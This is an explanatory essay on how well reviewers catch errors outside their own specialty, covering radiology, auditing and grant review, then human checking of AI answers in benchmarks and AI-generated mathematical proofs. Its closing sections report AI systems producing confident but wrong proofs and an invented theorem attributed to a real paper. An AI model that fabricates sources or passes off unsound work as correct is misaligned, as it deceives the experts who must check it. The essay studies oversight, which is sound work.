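The specialists' advantage looks much smaller as a share of all cancers. They had the highest sensitivities in double reading, at 77.0% and 70.7%, compared with an average of 68.6%. The first reader had already found most of the cancers that either reader would find, so even a large difference between second readers had a limited effect on the total. The extra cancers came to about one for every 3,000 women screened.

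### Auditors looking for planted errors

Radiologists seldom know how many errors a set of reports contains, so they can't tell what share a checker caught. Auditing researchers avoid this problem by putting known errors into documents and counting how many of them reviewers find. Auditors examine a company's accounts and record their tests and conclusions in working papers, which more senior colleagues review. Large firms organise this work by industry, so an auditor may spend years on banks and rarely see a hospital's accounts.

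Owhoso, Messier and Lynch (2002), in *Error detection by industry-specialized teams during sequential audit review*, tested audit seniors, and the managers above them, inside and outside the industry they specialized in. Within their industry, seniors found more of the mechanical errors (simple slips) and managers found more of the conceptual errors (complex mistakes of judgment), so the two ranks complemented each other. Owhoso and colleagues concluded that auditors working outside their industry were "not effective at detecting errors".

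They also tested whether a second layer of review makes up for the weakness of the first. They compared real teams, in which a manager and a senior reviewed the papers in sequence, with "nominal teams", in which a senior and a manager worked separately. A nominal team was credited with every error that at least one of its members found, so its score measures what two people could find if neither relied on the other.

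In their own industry, real teams matched the nominal teams on conceptual errors but found fewer mechanical ones, possibly because managers left those to the seniors. Outside their industry, real teams did worse than nominal teams on both kinds.

A senior and a manager who both review work outside their industry could together find fewer errors than either would find alone inside it. Suppose, using invented figures, that inside their industry seniors find 50% of mechanical errors and 20% of conceptual ones, that managers find 20% and 50%, and that what one finds doesn't depend on what the other finds. If there are equal numbers of each kind of error, a senior or manager working alone would find 35% of them, and a nominal team would find 60%. If all four rates halve outside the industry, the nominal team would find 32.5%, and a real team would find fewer than that.

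Outsiders did not do well even on mechanical errors, which seem to need little knowledge of the industry to catch. The unfamiliar material may have taken up so much of their attention that they overlooked these errors, or the errors may be easier to notice when a reviewer knows roughly what the figure should be.

In an experiment reported in *Auditors' self-perceived abilities in conducting domain audits*, Owhoso and Weickgenannt (2009) asked 144 industry-specialised audit seniors and managers to review two sets of working papers, one from banking and one from healthcare. Each set was familiar to one group of specialists and unfamiliar to the other, so differences in difficulty between the sets cancel out, as with the chess players' openings.

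Owhoso and Weickgenannt used the experiment to study confidence. After their reviews, the auditors rated their own ability to carry out an audit in their specialty much higher than their performance justified. Managers overestimated themselves about as much as seniors did. Auditors with below-average results were far more overconfident than those with above-average results, but this difference could be the statistical artefact that Mars describes.

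Senior colleagues who rely on these reviews may not notice the problem. Messier, Owhoso and Rakovski (2008), in *Can Audit Partners Predict Subordinates' Ability to Detect Errors?*, asked partners, who head audit teams, to predict which planted errors seniors and managers would find. The partners overestimated how many errors their subordinates would find. Their predictions were worse for conceptual errors than for mechanical ones, and no better for important errors than for unimportant ones. A partner may therefore decide against a further review when the earlier one missed the most important error.

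Industry knowledge probably matters more in some kinds of audit than in others. *Auditor performance variation*, which compares regulated with unregulated industries, cites Dunn and Mayhew (2004) for the view that auditors gain very detailed knowledge of an industry only when it is regulated. Banking and healthcare are both heavily regulated, so the gap between specialists in those two industries may be wider than the gap between specialists in, say, furniture and toys.

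### Does industry expertise matter in real audits?

Outside the laboratory, researchers usually judge an audit by whether errors in the accounts come to light later, for example when a company issues a restatement to correct accounts it has already published. *Heterogeneity in Expertise in a Credence Goods Setting* studied American audits by the four largest audit firms and found that companies were less likely to restate their accounts when the audit partner specialised in their industry, but only if the audit was difficult.

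Clients paid specialists more even for simple audits. According to the paper, clients do not know beforehand whether their audit will be simple or difficult, so they pay extra in case it is difficult. A surgeon who sends a scan to a radiologist also does not know beforehand how difficult it will be to read.

Restatements are an imperfect measure of quality because they include only the errors that someone found. Firms might also give specialists the audits most likely to go wrong, which would make the specialists look less effective than they are. *Auditor attributes and audit effectiveness through the lens of accounting errors* (Bhuiyan, Ferdous and colleagues, 2025) studied 266 large Australian companies over 11 years and also found fewer accounting errors where the audit firm or the partner specialised in the industry. Neither study followed the same auditors in and out of their specialty,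 so both measure the benefit of specialising, not how much worse an auditor does outside their specialty.

Skill can also carry over from one industry to another. NC State University describes a study of how well audit offices check the income tax accounts in companies' financial statements. Offices that had dealt with more complex tax issues made fewer tax-related errors, whichever industry they were auditing. Whether a reviewer is inside their own field depends on the part of the work they are checking. For income tax accounts, an auditor who knows tax but not the client's industry is arguably a matched reviewer, and an industry specialist may be an outsider.

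### When reviewers favour their own area

A radiologist gains little from agreeing with one report over another, but scientists often have a stake in the work they review. A favourable decision can bring money and attention to their own area, or to a competitor. Reviewers who work close to the subject may therefore know more about it but be less impartial.

In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, Li (2017) tried to measure both effects at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Committees of working scientists score grant applications, and the agency funds them almost entirely in order of score.

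A draft of the paper, Li (2013), *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, sets out the reasoning in a simple model. Each application has a true quality that nobody can observe, and it deserves money if that quality is above a threshold, *U*, the value of spending the money on something else. The reviewer forms an estimate of the quality, which is more precise if the application is in the reviewer's own area. For work in another area, the reviewer recommends funding if

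estimated quality > *U*

For work in their own area, the reviewer recommends it if

estimated quality > *U* − *B*

where *B* is the personal benefit of seeing that area funded. If *B* is large enough, a recommendation tells the committee nothing useful, and in the model the committee then funds none of these applications.

Knowledge and bias have different effects on strong and weak applications, which allows researchers to separate them. A reviewer who knows more will help strong applications and hurt weak ones, while a reviewer who favours their own area will help both. These invented figures illustrate the difference:

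| Reviewer | Strong applications funded | Weak applications funded |
|---|---|---|
| From another area | 30% | 15% |
| From the same area, without bias | 40% | 5% |
| From the same area, with bias | 45% | 12% |

In this example, bias cancels most of the improvement on weak applications. But the biased reviewer still separates strong applications from weak ones much better than the outsider, with a gap of 33 percentage points instead of 15.

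Li measured closeness and quality for almost 100,000 applications. Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Quality was harder to measure because most applicants got no money, so Li used the papers that applicants published on the proposed topic soon after the meeting, and the citations those papers received. This works even for rejected applications because standards for preliminary results are so high that many applicants have nearly finished the research before they apply. The papers also came out too early for the grant to have affected them.

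Good scientists are cited more, so applicants with many close reviewers may be better scientists. To allow for this, Li compared applicants at the same meeting who were cited by the same number of committee members. Some of these applicants were cited by more permanent members than others were. Permanent members serve four-year terms and have more influence than temporary members.

Each additional close permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, which is only about half a percentage point because NIH rejected more than 80% of applicants. Improving an application's quality by a quarter of a standard deviation had the same effect. At that rate, an improvement of a full standard deviation would have raised the chance by only about 12%, or roughly two percentage points. The committees' decisions seem to have been only loosely related to this measure of quality.

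Reviewers recognised good research better when somebody on the committee worked in the applicant's area. For those applicants, the correlation that Li uses to measure this ability was over 50% higher. Li estimated in the draft that if committees treated these applicants like any others, removing both the bias and the benefit of the reviewers' knowledge, the quality of NIH-funded research would fall by 2% to 3%. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) gives about 3% for the published version, in which Li concludes that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias.

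These results concern which research other scientists will cite, not whether it is correct. A reviewer from the same area may know what colleagues are excited about without being better at finding a flaw in the method. The study therefore supports the claim that closeness brings both knowledge and favouritism more strongly than the claim that close reviewers catch more errors.

### Why close reviewers can also be harsher

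Li's reviewers knew whose application they were judging and discussed it with other committee members. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues removed both influences in an experiment at an American medical school and found the opposite kind of distortion (*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, 2016).

In one study, 142 accomplished researchers scored 150 short proposals for research on hormone-related disease from 1 to 10 for their likely impact. About a third of the people invited to take part had published on the disease, a third had only written papers with someone who had, and a third had no link to it. Each evaluator scored 15 randomly assigned proposals, for a total of 2,130 scores. Evaluators didn't know who had written a proposal or who else was judging it.

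Boudreau and colleagues measured how close each evaluator was to each proposal by how much the keywords of the evaluator's own publications overlapped with those of the proposal. They used the standard keywords that librarians assign to medical papers. The closest evaluators gave scores about 1.1 points lower than the most distant ones.

Boudreau and colleagues considered three explanations:

- Distance makes judgments less precise. This would spread out the scores of distant evaluators without necessarily changing the average, so it doesn't explain why close evaluators were harsher.
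- Evaluators have private interests, such as holding back a competitor. The researchers concluded that the detailed pattern of scores didn't fit this.
- Experts notice more about a proposal, and most of the additional things they notice are faults. The researchers considered this the best explanation.

The third explanation is plausible because a proposal usually states its merits, while only someone who has done similar work may notice problems with its feasibility or method. If it is right, reviewers close to the field catch more errors, and distant ones give proposals too much credit. But Boudreau and colleagues had no independent measure of quality, so they couldn't tell whether the faults were real or serious enough to justify the lower scores.

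Even if every fault is real, harshness can make comparisons unfair. If all research has hidden weaknesses that only close reviewers see, a proposal will score lower when its reviewers understand it. If the effect is even across the whole range of distance, a proposal with three evaluators from the closest quarter would score about 0.8 points lower than the same proposal with three from the most distant quarter. Each proposal in the experiment had about 14 randomly chosen evaluators, so such differences largely averaged out. Only about three reviewers first assess an NIH application, which is too few for the differences to average out.

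Averaging has a disadvantage too, because it gives the many evaluators who missed a fault more weight than the few who saw it. Boudreau and colleagues calculated that relying on the closest evaluators would have moved proposals by an average of more than 30 places in the ranking of 150. They believe this ranking would have been more meaningful than one averaged across a larger, less expert group, particularly for the best proposals.

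Boudreau and colleagues also measured each proposal's novelty as the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature. Modest novelty raised scores, but high novelty lowered them by about as much as closeness to the evaluator's own expertise did. One reason may be that a highly novel proposal falls outside every evaluator's knowledge, so they misjudge it by applying familiar ideas. The researchers could not rule out that the most novel proposals really were less promising.

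Knowing an industry well can make auditors more lenient. *Encouraging Professional Skepticism in the Industry Specialization Era* (2017) reports experiments in which industry specialisation weakened some aspects of auditors' scepticism. Auditors with long experience of an industry know many innocent explanations for unusual figures and may accept one too readily. An outsider who knows none might ask more questions, though many would lead nowhere.

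Reviewers close to the subject were too generous in one setting, harsher in another and not suspicious enough in a third. Which way they lean seems to depend on what they have to gain and on whether their experience has taught them mainly about hidden faults or harmless oddities. So a hospital or funding agency can't correct for closeness by always adding or subtracting the same amount.

### How large is the effect?

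The studies measured different things, so only a rough comparison between professions is possible.

| Work under review | Result for closer or more specialised reviewers | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency body CT reports | 2.3 times as many clinically relevant discrepancies found | Bell and Patel |
| Screening mammograms | Two of eight radiologists found 25 of the 37 extra cancers | *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* |
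| Audit working papers | Effective at finding errors only inside their own industry | Owhoso and colleagues |
| NIH applications | Correlation used to measure recognition of good research over 50% higher | Li |
| Seed-grant proposals | Scores up to 1.1 points lower out of 10 | Boudreau and colleagues |

The body CT figure is the most direct estimate of how much more a checker finds when their field is closer to the work. If all eight radiologists did the same number of second readings, the mammography result would mean that each specialist found about six times as many extra cancers as each of the others. The grant studies don't count errors. The auditing experiment comes closest to testing the claim that experts lose their ability outside their own field, because it compared specialists working inside and outside their industry.

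Differences between checkers can have a small effect on the final product, as in mammography, where the first reader had already found most of the cancers. At NIH, removing the close reviewers' influence would have lowered quality by only 2% to 3%, partly because the committees' decisions depended on many things besides quality.

The effect can be much larger if the checker is the last person to see the work. Bell and Patel's primary members found relevant errors in about 44 of every 1,000 reports, and the secondary members in about 20. If the primary members caught 80% of the errors, there were 55 to find in every 1,000 reports, so the primary members missed 11 and the secondary members missed 35. Patients whose reports went to a secondary member would then have been about three times as likely to have an uncorrected error. But if the primary members caught only 40%, there were 110 errors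 to find, so the primary members missed 66 and the secondary members missed 90, about a third more. A department could find out which catch rate is closer to the truth by adding reports with known errors to the ones its radiologists normally review.

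## Can experts from another field judge AI answers?

The radiologists and auditors who missed errors were checking work from their own profession. People who check a general-purpose AI model may have to judge answers much further from their expertise, as when a physicist checks an answer about genetics. Rein and colleagues (2023) measured how well people answer questions that far outside their field in *GPQA*, a set of 448 questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They wanted hard questions for experiments on overseeing AI systems that know more than the people checking them.

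Rein and colleagues had specialists with a doctorate, or working towards one, write questions with four possible answers each. Other experts in the same field and skilled people from other fields then tried to answer them. The outsiders could search the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average. The experts scored 65%, or 74% after the researchers discounted mistakes that the experts later recognised as slips. The outsiders scored 34%.

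Guessing alone would give 25%, so these scores make the outsiders look better than they were. If someone knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest, the expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, which means that

*k* = (score − 25%) / 75%

By this measure, the experts scored about 53% of the way from chance to perfect (65% without the slips), and the outsiders about 12%. Even 12% may overstate what the outsiders knew, because they could score 33% without knowing any of the answers if they ruled out one wrong option on every question and guessed among the other three.

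AI models have since overtaken both groups. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), which introduces a newer test called Humanity's Last Exam, cites GPQA as an example of how quickly models can reach near-perfect scores. An outsider's opinion is much less useful when the model is usually right. Suppose a model answers 90% of such questions correctly, and a checker works out each answer independently and objects whenever their answers differ. If wrong answers are spread evenly over the wrong options, the results would be as follows.

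| Checker | Objections per 100 answers | Share of objections that are justified | Errors among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert who scores 65% | 40 | 22% | 2% |
| Outsider who scores 34% | 67 | 12% | 7% |

The outsider objects to two-thirds of the answers, but those answers are hardly more likely to be wrong than the rest of the model's output, 10% of which is wrong. The expert's objections are more often correct, but nearly four in five are mistaken.

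### What GPQA leaves open

The gap between experts and outsiders would probably be smaller on ordinary questions. The question writers aimed for questions that outsiders couldn't answer even with a search engine, and Rein and colleagues selected questions partly by whether outsiders failed them. This selection exaggerates the experts' advantage, much as a set of referred tumours exaggerates the advantage of bone specialists over other radiologists.

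GPQA's outsiders were also further from the subject than a radiologist working in another subspecialty, because a physicist may have studied little chemistry since school. The scores therefore don't measure how much accuracy an organic chemist would lose on an inorganic chemistry question. The loss could be close to zero or close to the full 41 points between the corrected scores.

Besides, the outsiders had to produce answers, not check a model's answers with the reasoning shown. Evidence on checking has to come from studies in which people judge existing answers.

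### Doctors rating the same medical answers

Singhal, Tu and colleagues (2025) included a small study of this kind in *Toward expert-level medical question answering with large language models*, their paper on Google's medical model Med-PaLM 2. They took 20 questions that specialists at Stanford had sent to a consultation service while caring for patients. For each question, they collected answers from the model, a generalist, and a specialist in the same field as the doctor who had asked.

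Twelve other doctors then ranked the three answers by usefulness, without knowing who had written them. One of the twelve was a specialist in the relevant field and eleven were generalists.

| Preference | Specialist raters | Generalist raters |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist's answer over the model's | About 60% | About 60% |
| Model's answer over the generalist's | 65% | About 50% |

Both groups of raters preferred the specialists' answers to the model's by about the same degree. Only the specialist raters preferred the model's answers to the generalists'. Singhal and colleagues concluded that highly specialised raters may become important as models approach human performance, because less specialised raters may miss the remaining differences.

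That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. With one specialist per question, 65% means 13 rankings out of 20, and tossing a coin 20 times would give 13 or more heads about 13% of the time. The specialists' true preference could be anywhere from about 41% to 85%. The study also had no reference standard to show whether the model's answers really were better.

The doctors also judged whether each answer contained an error serious enough to harm a patient. The specialists found no such error in 17 of the model's 20 answers, compared with 19 of the generalists' and 18 of the specialists'. So they rated the model's answers as more useful than the generalists' but slightly less safe, though a difference of two answers means little.

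Most generalist raters considered the answers from all three sources harmless. But when Singhal and colleagues required 80% of them to agree, 15 of the specialists' answers passed, compared with 16 of the model's and 17 of the generalists'. The generalist raters may have noticed risks that specialists take for granted, or they may have mistaken sound but unfamiliar advice for dangerous advice. The study doesn't show which explanation is right, and the generalist and specialist ratings aren't directly comparable because a single specialist judged each answer.

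In a larger comparison by Singhal and colleagues, a pool of 15 doctors from areas including family medicine, cardiology, paediatrics and surgery compared the model's answers with physicians' answers to 1,066 health questions from the public. The doctors preferred the model's answers on eight of nine criteria. The exception was inaccurate or irrelevant content.

Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that answer length may have influenced the ratings. On a smaller set of these questions, the model's median answer was 794 characters, compared with about 338 for the physicians. A longer answer can look more thorough, perhaps especially to a rater who can't judge the details. The researchers also call for closer study of how raters' specialisation affects their ratings.

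Even a much larger version of the 20-question study would measure only the benefit of specialising, because its less specialised raters were generalists.

### Does specialty affect agreement between raters?

HealthBench is a collection of AI answers to health questions, which physicians graded by deciding whether each answer met a written criterion. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgments by 186 physicians, usually with two physicians judging each case. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

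Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that physicians disagreed more or less often when they graded AI answers within their own specialty (p = 0.40), although the HealthBench paper had named differences in specialty as one possible cause of disagreement.

The researchers had to infer each physician's specialty because the data were anonymous. A language model sorted the questions into 26 specialties, and each physician was assigned the specialty most common among the other cases they had graded. On average, only 42% of a physician's cases were in their assigned specialty. Family medicine and internal medicine made up 41% of the questions, so the method could easily label a dermatologist as a family doctor.

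Errors of that kind make real differences look smaller. Suppose physicians disagree five percentage points less often when working in their own specialty. If 60% of the gradings labelled "matched" and 20% of those labelled "unmatched" were really matched, the data would show a difference of only two points. Borgohain and Mariathas call their own test underpowered, meaning it could easily miss a real effect. The test also measures disagreement rather than error.

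Borgohain and Mariathas also found that differences between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in grades, while differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The 2.4% reflects only how lenient each physician is on average, so it doesn't show that the choice of rater hardly matters. A cardiologist who grades heart questions well and skin questions badly could have the same average as a dermatologist with the opposite pattern. The effect of specialty would then be part of the remaining 81.8%, which varies from case to case and which they mostly couldn't explain.

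When a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, the odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high as when there was no uncertainty. Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Some apparent failures of expertise may therefore happen because the rater wasn't given enough information, as when a radiologist reads a scan without the patient's history.

Raters can also disagree because of what an answer leaves out. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, two groups of physicians graded answers from 23 model runs on 250 cases. Their agreement was substantial but uneven. The answers that were difficult to grade were often broadly plausible but didn't specify when a patient needs emergency care or which limits apply to a medicine. A specialist would probably be better at noticing such gaps, because the text contains nothing obviously wrong that would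 alert an outsider.

Experts may avoid choosing a side outside their own area if the rating system lets them. In *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), three physicians compared the realism of simulated patients in 41 scenarios. One of them, a gastroenterologist, rated the patients "comparable" in 22 scenarios, most of them unrelated to digestive disease. In the other 19, the three physicians agreed much more often.

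The paper attributes the ties to a lack of confidence outside the specialty. That would be encouraging, since experts often don't notice when they lack the knowledge to judge. But dropping one doctor's ties would raise agreement whatever the reason for them, because the other physicians nearly always preferred the same simulator. The ties also came from only one doctor, and HealthBench's grades can't show whether others would do the same, because physicians must mark each criterion as met or not met even when they are unsure.

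Some researchers have no suitable raters. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined the accuracy of Google's AI-written search summaries on medical questions, which required 41,180 separate judgments. The research staff had no clinical expertise, so they used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the grader. On 3,000 examples that physicians had already graded, the model agreed with the physicians slightly better than the physicians agreed with one another (0.707 compared with 0.681, where 1 is perfect agreement).

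How reassuring that is depends on how accurate the physicians are. If they and the model make mistakes independently, the model only has to be more accurate than the average physician in the sample to pass this test. Physicians working outside their specialties would lower that average, so a weaker model could pass.

### Errors that expert reviewers let through

Humanity's Last Exam is useful for studying how people check answers because each of its 2,500 questions came with an official answer and a detailed explanation, much as an AI answer may come with its reasoning. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed to the questions. According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the reviewers held graduate degrees in their fields and chose submissions from their own domain. But Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) explain in *Humanity's Last Exam* that reviewers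 did not have to verify a solution if doing so would take more than five minutes.

Many errors got through. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that an audit by FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for research, found incorrect or misleading answers to about 29% of the biology and chemistry questions. When Phan and colleagues arranged their own check, experts disputed 15.4% of answers overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The 18% rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to count a question as disputed, so part of the gap between the audits comes from how they settled disagreements.

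Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, reviewed all 2,500 questions. They approved 668 unchanged, corrected 1,143 and left 689 unresolved. Some corrections changed only the explanation or the formatting, so not all of the 1,143 corrected questions had wrong answers.

Among the mathematics questions that failed the first stage of this audit, 37% of the answers and 66% of the explanations were invalid. The figures for biology and medicine were almost the same. The original reviewers could see these explanations, so seeing the reasoning did not reliably help them find mistakes. However, some reviewers may not have followed the reasoning closely because they had a five-minute limit.

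People with little specialist knowledge could have found some of the errors. One chemistry question relied on molecular masses that didn't add up, which a reviewer could have discovered by doing the arithmetic. In auditing, this would be a mechanical error.

Another question, about speculative decoding, needed a better understanding of the subject. Speculative decoding speeds up a language model by having a second model draft text for the first to accept or reject. The task was to say how often drafts would be accepted if the same model did both jobs. The correct answer is 100%, because the method accepts a draft according to the ratio of the two models' probabilities, and that ratio is exactly 1 if the models are identical. The official answer was less than 100%, on the grounds that computer chips carry out the two calculations in slightly different ways. The detail about the chips is true,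 which could make the wrong answer convincing to a computer scientist from another area.

These audits don't show that reviewers would miss as many errors in ordinary work, because the exam's design led to an unusually high share of wrong official answers among the questions they reviewed. A question went to reviewers only if leading AI models failed it, and a model that answered correctly was still marked as failing if the official answer was wrong. About 13,000 questions passed this filter, out of more than 70,000 attempts. If 3% of 70,000 attempts had involved a wrong official answer that the models never matched, those 2,100 would have made up 16% of the questions that reached reviewers. The audits also can't be used to calculate the share of errors that reviewers caught, because they count only the errors that survived review.

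On questions where Zhai and colleagues had corrected the wording or the answer, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 19% to 49%. Many apparent AI errors were therefore errors by the people who wrote the questions. The auditors used AI models to look for suspect questions and suggest corrections, which may have biased some of the corrected answers towards the models' own, although human experts made the final decisions.

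Zhai and colleagues also ran into the limits of their own expertise. They left a question unresolved if, for example, experts disagreed or the team lacked the knowledge to settle it, and they recorded what kind of specialist it needed. Although the audit was large and used several teams of experts, 689 questions, more than a quarter of the exam, remained unresolved. That number overstates the shortage of expertise, because the team also counted questions from subjects with less clear-cut answers as unresolved, as a precaution.

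None of the three audits compares reviewers by how close their own subfield was to the question. A reviewer who chose chemistry could have been an organic chemist checking a question about the mass of a protein. GPQA compared people at two distances from the subject, but they answered questions rather than judging answers. Neither the Med-PaLM 2 study nor the HealthBench work had experts of known specialty judge AI answers in their own subfield, in a neighbouring one and in a different science. We therefore don't know how quickly a rater's accuracy falls with distance from their own subfield.

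The corrected exam would be good material for measuring how well experts catch faults outside their own branch, since many of the corrections include a faulty answer, a repaired version and a label for the type of fault. Chemists from several branches could judge faulty and repaired answers from their own branch and others. Researchers would need about 160 judgments of faulty answers at each distance from the judge's own branch to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of faults caught from 70% to 55%. This is eight times the number of specialist rankings in the Med-PaLM 2 study, but a small fraction of the judgments in HealthBench.

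## What happens when one AI result draws on several subfields?

Most questions in GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam belong to a single science, so an organiser can at least try to send a chemistry question to a chemist. A result that joins ideas from two or three subfields may have no single reviewer whose expertise covers all of it. AI systems have produced several such results in mathematics, and mathematicians have publicly discussed how they checked them.

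### A geometry problem solved with number theory

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. The simplest arrangements give few pairs. A row of *n* points gives *n* − 1, and a square grid gives about 2*n* (OpenAI, 2026).

Erdős got more pairs from the grid by choosing a different distance. If neighbouring points are 1 apart, each point well inside the grid has 4 others at distance 1 but 12 at distance 5, because 25 is both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size turns those 12 distances into unit distances. Other distances do better still, such as √325, which gives each point 24 partners. With larger grids the number of partners per point can grow without limit, but it grows more slowly than any fixed power of *n*. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better, and most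 experts agreed with him for nearly 80 years.

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased general-purpose model had disproved the conjecture during tests on a collection of Erdős's problems. The model proved that for infinitely many values of *n*, some arrangement has at least *n* to the power 1 + δ pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014.

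The method came from algebraic number theory, which studies number systems larger than the ordinary fractions. Erdős's grid corresponds to one of the simplest of these systems, the numbers *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. The model used much larger systems, called number fields. Each field has its own version of the whole numbers, which form a grid, and the number of dimensions of that grid is the field's degree. Alon, Bloom and colleagues, in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, give a simplified version of the proof, which works roughly as follows:

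1. Choose a number field and an ordinary prime number that splits, within that field, into many pairs of mirror-image factors.
2. Combine factors from the different pairs. The many possible combinations produce a large supply of numbers that lie exactly one unit from zero.
3. Take a block of the field's grid, suitably scaled, and project it onto the plane. Any two points that differ by one of the numbers from step 2 are then one unit apart.
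4. Repeat with fields of higher and higher degree.

Invented figures show why this beats Erdős's grid. Suppose every two extra dimensions multiply the number of points by 1,000 and the number of partners per point by 2. Then 20 dimensions give 10³⁰ points with about a thousand partners each, and 40 dimensions give 10⁶⁰ points with about a million each. In both cases, the number of partners is roughly the number of points to the power 0.1. The simplest worked example in the paper by Alon and colleagues gives a power of only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed positive power eventually overtakes Erdős's grid, where the power shrinks towards zero as the number of points grows.

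The method fails if the fields become complicated too quickly as their degree rises. Number theorists have known since the 1960s how to build infinite class field towers, which are endless sequences of fields that avoid this. Few people who worked on the geometry problem would have had a reason to learn about these towers.

### Who was able to check it?

Two OpenAI researchers asked Daniel Litt, who works in algebraic and arithmetic geometry, to check the proof because he knew about class field towers. He had little experience of the unit distance problem, but he soon convinced himself that the solution was correct. Litt was one of the nine mathematicians who wrote the companion paper. Two others, Arul Shankar and Melanie Matchett Wood, had never come across the problem before they heard of the solution.

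Others knew the geometry better. Noga Alon had heard Erdős lecture on the problem several times, and Thomas Bloom had included it in a list of ten leading Erdős problems a month earlier. Tim Gowers, a Fields Medalist, had thought about the problem a little. But he wrote that he lacked the background in algebraic number theory to assess the disproof in detail, and commented instead on what it implied about AI. So although the paper has nine authors, we can't assume that all nine independently checked the proof.

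An expert in the method could check this proof without being an expert on the problem. Its geometrical steps are short and use little more than counting and averaging, so a number theorist is at little disadvantage there, whereas a geometer who had never encountered class field towers would have had much more to learn. Similarly, an auditor who knew tax could be a matched reviewer for a company's tax accounts without knowing the client's industry. Litt was less comfortable judging the result's importance and left that to colleagues who knew the area.

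The proof was also unusually easy to check for such a prominent result. Victor Wang, another of the nine, points out that the simplified version is only a few pages long for a reader with a semester or two of graduate number theory. He thinks a somewhat longer argument might have been harder to verify, because people would have been less willing to spend time on the details.

The nine checked the proof and also improved it. The model had used several prime numbers at once and balanced them carefully against the complexity of the field. Sawin saw that one prime was enough. The balancing was unnecessary in any case, because Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had published a stronger construction of the fields in 2021.

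Sawin also explained why a number theorist might have given up on the idea. The natural first attempt is to fix one number field and let the number of points grow, but then every field gives essentially the same result as Erdős's grid. Nothing in that calculation suggests that fields of higher degree would help. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample and thought of letting the degree rise, but he found the idea daunting because it often fails.

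According to Bloom, to find the counterexample a person would have had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove something Erdős believed, think it worth exploring other number fields, and know enough about class field towers. Wood believes that the nine could have found it in about the time they spent studying the model's solution if someone had brought them together for that purpose, but nobody had a reason to do so. Litt suggests that incentives to specialise may have kept mathematicians from finding some good results.

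Wood also worried about credit, because the model's paper did not properly cite closely related ideas in the literature. When human authors leave out such work, readers assume that they didn't know it and had the ideas independently, but a model has in some sense seen all of it. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming".

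The unit distance case is a success that OpenAI chose to publicise, so it doesn't show how often reviewers approve AI proofs that are wrong. Wood makes this point too, and adds that it will often be easier for an AI system to convince people that it has a proof than to find a correct one.

### Proofs that looked right at first

First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, provides a less selective record. It tests AI systems on problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published. According to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, 11 mathematicians posted the first ten problems on 5 February 2026 and released their solutions on 14 February. In the team's own trials, AI systems produced confident proofs for all ten problems, but only those for the ninth and tenth were correct. Other people submitted proofs that looked credible,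 but experts began to question them almost immediately after the solutions came out.

OpenAI's attempt on problem 2 is the clearest example. The company had worked on the problems for a week with feedback from human experts, and its chief scientist said six of its ten solutions had a high chance of being correct. OpenAI at first included problem 2 among the six, but decided its proof was wrong after reading First Proof's commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. That left problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10 as likely successes. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* also gives OpenAI a total of five, and gives six to Aletheia, an AI agent from Google DeepMind, though not all experts accepted one of Aletheia's proofs.

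If reviewers miss many errors outside their own subspecialty, one would expect some errors to pass a first reading and be caught later by a specialist. But OpenAI does not say who first judged problem 2 or what they specialised in. The later readers could also compare the proof with a correct solution, an advantage unrelated to their field.

### What the referees found in June

First Proof made its second batch a formal test, with expert referees for every solution. Harvard FAS reports that the organisers considered human referees essential because AI systems can take unconventional routes and can invent answers. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave ten new problems to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and to three university teams' systems, which make repeated calls to public models. One system produced nothing for one problem, so there were 39 solutions to judge.

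The mathematicians who contributed the problems suggested referees who knew the area, and the organisers recruited three for each problem, 30 in all. Two or three of them read each solution without knowing which system had produced it. They could ask each other to clarify mathematical points, but had to reach their own verdicts. The organisers told referees that a proof with an error needed only minor revisions if a mathematician who knew the area could be trusted to fix it without another review.

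The editors rated 5 of the 39 solutions essentially flawless and rejected 19. Another 12 needed minor revisions, and 3 needed major ones. Seven of the ten problems received a passing solution from at least one system. No system came close to solving Larry Guth's problem in metric geometry, which asks when one four-dimensional box can be mapped onto another under certain limits on stretching.

Judging from the referees' reports, a reader would need much more specialist knowledge to notice some faults than others.

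| Area of the problem | Fault in one of the solutions | What a reader would need to notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Metric geometry | An inequality whose two sides grow at different rates if all lengths are doubled | A routine check used in many fields |
| Metric geometry | An invented theorem, attributed to a real paper | A copy of the paper |
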